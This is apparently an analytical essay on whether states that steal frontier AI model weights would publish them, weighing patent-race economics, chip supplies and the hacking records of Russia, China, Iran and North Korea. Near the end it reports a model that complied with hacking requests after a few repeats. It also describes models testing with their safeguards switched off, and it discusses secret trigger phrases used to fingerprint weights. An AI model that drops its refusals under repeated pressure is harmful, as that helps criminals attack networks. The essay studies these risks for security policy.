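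Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, replied to Parchomovsky that followers would seldom get the chance to block a leader's patent by publishing, because American law then favoured whoever had the idea first. They also argued that a follower should publish only if it has little hope of overtaking the leader, since publishing could otherwise block its own patent. The United States now favours the first to apply, and Parchomovsky had expected such a system to give followers more time to publish.

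*Defensive Publications in an R&D Race* (Bar, 2006) models a race with several stages and finds that companies publish when they are behind and the rival is close to winning. After publication, an invention must be better to qualify for a patent. This sets both companies back, and the longer race gives the follower time to catch up. *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2005) shows that even a company that still wants the patent may disclose research for this reason.

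Publishing research can stop a leader from getting a patent because the law requires an invention to be new, but an AI developer does not need a patent to keep its next model to itself. A state that publishes the current model therefore does not raise the standard the next one must meet for the developer to have exclusive control of it, though it may slow the developer down by reducing its income.

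*Knowledge Disclosure as Intellectual Property Rights Protection* (Ponce, 2007) notes that disclosing research makes a rival less likely to get a patent but also makes the rival's own research cheaper. Publishing stolen model weights, by contrast, helps only people other than the model's owner, who learns nothing from seeing its own weights online.

A state might still follow part of this logic. If it believed it could not catch up and the leader was about to gain a decisive advantage, it might publish simply to prevent one company or country from holding the lead alone. This would work only if the state stole the model that gave the leader that advantage and other countries had enough computing power to use it.

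### What the calculation leaves out

A state might gain more by threatening to publish a stolen model than by publishing it. Parchomovsky expected a follower's threat to publish to be credible enough to get it a licence from the leader. But he doubted that companies would often reach a deal, because a leader that paid one rival would attract demands from others. Lichtman and colleagues were more optimistic about bargaining. A follower can bring its unpublished article to the meeting and shred it if the leader agrees to terms, but a state could not convincingly destroy stolen weights in the same way.

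The state might still use the threat of publishing to deter something, such as new sanctions, without promising to delete anything. If this brought benefits worth 0.2 units a month that faded as the model aged, it would raise the state's u in the earlier example from 0.1 to 0.3, enough to make publishing and keeping equally good for it. To maintain the threat, the state would have to keep stealing newer models.

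The calculation also leaves out effects on third countries unless the state includes them in G. A publisher might want other governments to depend less on American companies and count that as a benefit to itself, but it could hardly ask for their gratitude without admitting to the theft. Criminals might also use the model to harm countries friendly to the publisher.

The calculation also leaves out precedent. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, escaped from its target and became public. Axelrod and Iliev point out that this weakened the norm against cyber sabotage and alerted operators of power stations and factories elsewhere to their own vulnerabilities. They suspect the attackers gave these effects too little weight because the attackers did not expect the worm to escape. A state that published a rival's model would find it harder to object when someone published its own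 companies' models.

Finally, governments do not always act as a single, careful decision-maker. The service that stole the weights may want to protect its access, while another wants credit for a spectacular release. Two GRU units cooperated in 2016, but the people who choose to publish may not be the ones who lose access. A leader may want revenge or prestige, and an employee with a grievance, like Joshua Schulte at the CIA, may publish without permission.

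Leaders can also misjudge their rivals. Parchomovsky observes that a company may publish because it overestimates a rival's progress, or because it believes it is in a race when it isn't. Governments know even less about a foreign AI company's unreleased work. A state that wrongly thought it was about to lose for good might publish a model it would have been better off keeping.

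## Which states would have reason to publish

US officials most often accuse Russia, China, Iran and North Korea of serious hacking. Any of them might like to hurt an American AI company, but they differ in how much they could do with a stolen model without publishing it, and in how much further the United States could punish them.

### Russia

Russia appears to have the most reason to publish, because it has few chips to run a stolen model on and a history of putting stolen files online.

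Russia is short of advanced chips. It makes none itself, its supercomputers predate the full-scale war in Ukraine, and US sanctions have halted its imports of the chips needed to train AI models, according to *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Smugglers have filled part of the gap. GZERO Media's *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia* describes a Mumbai pharmaceutical company that reportedly sold Russian firms more than 1,000 servers with Nvidia H100 chips between April and August 2024. But deliveries through unofficial channels have since fallen sharply, according to CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026).

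In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit data centres that held about 11 per cent of Russia's capacity. Full repairs could take six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reports that the attacks put all three of the technology company Yandex's supercomputers out of service, including the most powerful one Russia has publicly disclosed.

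Russia's models are well behind the best American and Chinese ones. Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, released new versions of its GigaChat model in November 2026. Yandex has said it trained one of its 2025 models from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen.

Even so, Russia has enough chips to use a stolen model in secret. If each of the 1,000 smuggled servers held the usual eight H100s, they contained about 8,000 chips. That was about one two-thousandth of the world's total, which was equivalent to 17.1 million H100s (Stanford HAI, 2026), and far too few to train a frontier model or sell one worldwide. But three such servers have enough memory for a model as large as Kimi K3, so 1,000 could hold more than 300 copies, enough for the GRU's hackers to use the model against Ukraine every day.

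If Russia published the weights, Ukraine would get the same model. Ukrainians can already buy access to American models, but not with the safeguards removed, and Ukraine's hackers have plenty of Russian targets. Russia would also gain nothing commercially, so its motive would have to be political. The business of running the free model would go to companies with more chips, nearly all of them American or Chinese.

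Russia's record is also weaker evidence than it seems. The GRU lost little by publishing the Democrats' emails, and nobody has proved that Russia released the NSA's tools. The record suggests that Russia would publish a model it had finished with, or one whose owner already knew Russia had stolen it, but gives much less reason to think it would give up a model its hackers were still using.

Publication might still make the model easier for Russia to run. A new decree lets Russian companies use data centres abroad with the security services' permission, and a Kazakh bank has announced an order for up to 300 servers with Nvidia's latest chips. A Russian company could hardly run secretly stolen American weights on a foreign company's machines, but once the weights were public, it could say it had downloaded them.

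### China

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smuggled chips equal about 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of China's total. They probably explain much of the difference between the 5 per cent figure and Epoch AI's other estimate of about 10 per cent. China's own chip production will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

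China's models are much closer to the frontier than its hardware is. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind on one general measure. China's known hackers have preferred to keep what they took to themselves, as they did with the NSA exploits they used in secret. In 2022 a Chinese government agency described NSA tools it said it had found in a university's network, but it did so to accuse the Americans and did not post working copies.

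China would have the most to lose by publishing a model that speeds up AI research. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, imagines that OpenAI has an internal model that makes its research five times as fast. A country that was behind could steal the model, use it to speed up its own research, and perhaps overtake the leader. A shortage of chips would limit the benefit to China, since researchers need computing power to test the model's ideas. The shortage also makes publication even less attractive, because Google, Anthropic and Meta could run many more copies of the published model than Chinese companies could. OpenAI would suffer, but the American lead over China might grow.

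Keeping such a model secret would be difficult, though. The model could speed up Chinese research only if it reached researchers at companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which compete with one another and whose employees change jobs. The government could restrict it to one company or a state laboratory, but would then benefit less. It might accept a growing risk of a leak without wanting to publish the model.

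China would have less reason to keep stolen weights to itself if they came from an ordinary model already on sale. Chinese companies can nearly match such a model, and China has less revenue to lose than the United States if prices collapse. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. But the Chinese companies already push prices down with their own free models, and a stolen model released for free would take users from them too.

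China also has more to lose from punishment than Russia does. It still depends on foreign memory chips, Nvidia hardware and data centres abroad, and the United States could further restrict its access to all three.

### Iran and North Korea

The United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train the frontier models in Epoch AI's database, according to an August 2026 chart by the author Dror Poleg, so Iran and North Korea account for almost none. Sanctions bar both from buying AI chips legally. Iranian developers have mostly adapted foreign open-weight models to Persian, as with Dorna, a small version of Meta's Llama 3, and North Korea has released no model that outsiders use. Either country could still have smuggled in the few servers needed to run a stolen model.

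Iran resembles the disruptive state with little computing power even more closely than Russia does. It has no AI industry to protect, and hackers linked to it have repeatedly published stolen material, including the Trump campaign's files, the passports of Iran International's staff and, in 2021, the personal data of users of an Israeli gay dating app. But these thefts were much easier than stealing a frontier developer's weights would be. The hackers got into the Trump campaign with stolen passwords, whereas model weights are protected by defences meant to stop at least criminal gangs and insiders. Iran may have a stronger motive than China to publish weights, but it is less likely to obtain them.

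North Korea has published stolen material when it felt insulted. In 2014 its hackers broke into Sony Pictures, which had made a comedy about killing Kim Jong Un, and posted emails, salary lists and unreleased films under the name Guardians of Peace. Since then, North Korean hackers have mostly stolen money. The FBI blamed them for taking about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

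A government that steals for money would rather sell the weights than give them away. Banerjee thinks other countries might pay more than $100 million for them, but doubts that they are worth much while free models are only a couple of months behind. $100 million is less than a tenth of what North Korea stole from the crypto exchange Bybit, so it might earn more by using the model to find its next victims. Publishing the weights would end its chance to sell them and give the exchanges it robs a better tool for finding their weaknesses.

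### The cost of being caught

Banerjee considers it unlikely that any state would publish stolen weights. The developer could easily prove the model was its own, for example by training it to give a particular response to a secret phrase and then trying the phrase on the published copy. Being known to have stolen a frontier model from the United States would harm the state's diplomatic relations. Developers would also improve their security, which might prevent the state from stealing another model, though Banerjee suspects it would have other chances because security is hard.

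Secret phrases and fingerprinting show whose model it is but not who took it. Investigators identified the GRU within months in 2016, but nobody has publicly identified the Shadow Brokers.

Being identified has also not stopped states from trying again. The United States publicly blamed the GRU in 2016, and by the following summer the GRU had attacked Macron's campaign and launched NotPetya. The United States blamed North Korea for the Sony attack in December 2014 and imposed new sanctions in January 2015. North Korean hackers then stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and released WannaCry in 2017. Within a year of the US charges, Robert, the persona behind the Trump campaign leaks, was threatening to release more emails.

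These examples suggest that diplomatic embarrassment is a weak deterrent, at least for governments already under heavy sanctions. But the examples don't include operations that governments called off because they feared the response, since outsiders would not hear of those.

The United States might also respond far more strongly to the publication of a frontier model than to leaked emails. It has already threatened China over distillation, which is much less serious. In July 2026, the US treasury secretary said that sanctions and additions to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, "will be on the table", according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). Stealing a model's weights and publishing them would be harder to dismiss as a terms-of-service dispute. But the government's distillation advisory in September contained no penalties, so the threat is better evidence of how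 seriously the US takes its AI lead than of what it would do.

The United States does not seem to have settled on a response. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first, which suggests that no convincing one exists. This uncertainty might make a cautious government hold back, but a reckless one could assume that any punishment would be light.

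The United States' options also vary by country. It has already used many of its economic sanctions against Russia, and it answered NotPetya with further sanctions and criminal charges. It could give Ukraine more weapons or attack Russian networks, but it would have to be careful because Russia has nuclear weapons. China has more trade to lose than Russia. Iran has the most reason to fear a military response on top of a diplomatic one, since the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Banerjee's argument is therefore most persuasive for China and least persuasive for Russia.

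### What criminals and small states would gain

A state that wanted disorder would need the model to let people do harm that they could not already do with free ones. The strongest evidence that a model might do this comes from hacking tests. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that two OpenAI models with their safeguards against hacking switched off broke into a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network had stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. Britain's cybersecurity agency responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

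A simulated network with nobody actively defending it is easier than a well-guarded real one. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests AI models' security, also found a big improvement in September, on tests that included finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

| Share of tasks solved | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown flaws, easy | 14% | 63% |
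| Finding unknown flaws, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Finding unknown flaws, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Finding unknown flaws, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Carrying out an attack from start to finish | 27% | 59% |

Criminals do not need a stolen model to avoid safeguards, because the safeguards on free models are weak. In AISI's July tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused to help with hacking but complied after a few repeated requests. A stolen model would be more capable, but free models would gain most of that ability anyway. If free models stay six or seven months behind in hacking, they should match GPT-6 Astra in the spring of 2027, so publishing Astra in December 2026 would give criminals a head start of three to five months.

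The head start could be longer. AISI warned that the gap it measured did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps of 2026, and Kimi K3 rarely got all the way through even AISI's older, easier network. A few months would also be enough to do a lot of damage, as WannaCry struck only four weeks after the release of EternalBlue.

Small states might benefit more than criminals from published weights. Gangs already make money from stolen passwords and neglected computers, and a better model would not help them launder what they steal. A government with few skilled hackers could run the model on bought or rented servers and attack targets it could not attack before. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the spread of AI hacking tools is highly likely to enable more states and non-state groups to break into networks.

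They could also do so without the developer watching. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 US government report on open models, describes how OpenAI and Microsoft cut off state-linked hackers who were using OpenAI's models. The companies could not have done this if the hackers had run the models on their own machines. The report also warned that published American weights could help hostile states' armed forces and spies and undercut US chip controls, but said nobody knew how much the weights would add to what those states could already do.

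The publishing state could not direct how others used the weights. A foreign ministry that wanted a crisis in Washington in October might get a wave of cyberattacks on hospitals in Brazil the following March. The state could count only on alarm at the release itself, and that might fade if nothing dramatic followed.

### How publication could backfire

Publishing the weights would probably also do some damage in the publisher's own country, as NotPetya did in Russia. China has a huge number of connected businesses to protect, and its leaders value order. Uren doubts they will stay comfortable for long with powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove, even Chinese models. A more capable American model would presumably worry them more.

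Iran is also badly exposed. In June 2025, a group widely linked to Israel disrupted Iran's Bank Sepah and destroyed about $90 million of cryptocurrency at the exchange Nobitex. That group evidently does not need a stolen model, but less skilled opponents of the Iranian government might use one to attempt similar attacks. North Korea is in the least danger because very few of its people can use the internet, but its government relies on hacking for money and would face better-equipped victims.

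If a state published the weights, investigators would also search the owner's systems for the thief. They might find the state's other intrusions, at that company and at others with the same weaknesses, so its intelligence service could lose several sources because of one release.

Other AI developers would tighten their security too. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted wanted tamper-resistant hardware to hold model weights, and partnerships in which government helps pay for protection that no company could justify by itself. A public theft would greatly strengthen the case for funding both. Some of these measures would slow developers down, which a state trying to erase their lead would welcome, but the tighter security would also make the next model much harder to steal.

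The model's owner might respond by releasing a better one. Banerjee expects a company whose model was stolen to sell its best model and use its larger computing capacity to outcompete anyone selling the stolen one. If the company had a stronger model nearly ready, the state that published the weights might gain only a few weeks of lower prices and push the company to move faster. A rushed release could also be less safe for everyone, including that state's own citizens.

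Or the leader might become more secretive and offer its strongest models only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If Russia or Iran published the weights, Chinese companies could therefore lose access to the model answers they allegedly train on.

### Models on sale and unreleased models

A state's reason to publish depends heavily on which model it has stolen. If the model is already on sale, anyone with an account can use it, so publishing removes only the price, the safeguards and the owner's ability to cut people off. Software makers and security teams will also have had some time to use it. The state gives up little by publishing such a model, but the release changes less than the release of an unsold model would.

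An unreleased model would be more valuable to steal. Covino and Delaney argue in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* that the real danger to the United States is the theft of models that companies are still developing or using internally, because those models are the most advanced. In August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra went on sale, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking, and it had strengthened its security controls accordingly. A model at that level can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A thief who published the weights that month would have given attackers the model's new abilities before most defenders could use them.

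However, the advantage of an unreleased model may not last long. GPT-6 Astra went on sale within a couple of months of that announcement, after which a thief would have had only a copy of an ordinary product. An unfinished model may also be unreliable. The most valuable model to steal is therefore one the company intends to keep to itself for a long time, perhaps because it is too dangerous to sell or because it speeds up the company's own research.

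The argument about computing power is stronger for a model that is good mainly at AI research than it is for spying. Russia could run such a model but has too few chips to train much with its help, so it would lose little by publishing it. The benefits would go to the companies able to train the next generation of models, which are American and, some way behind, Chinese. Russia might end one company's lead this way but fall further behind both the United States and China.
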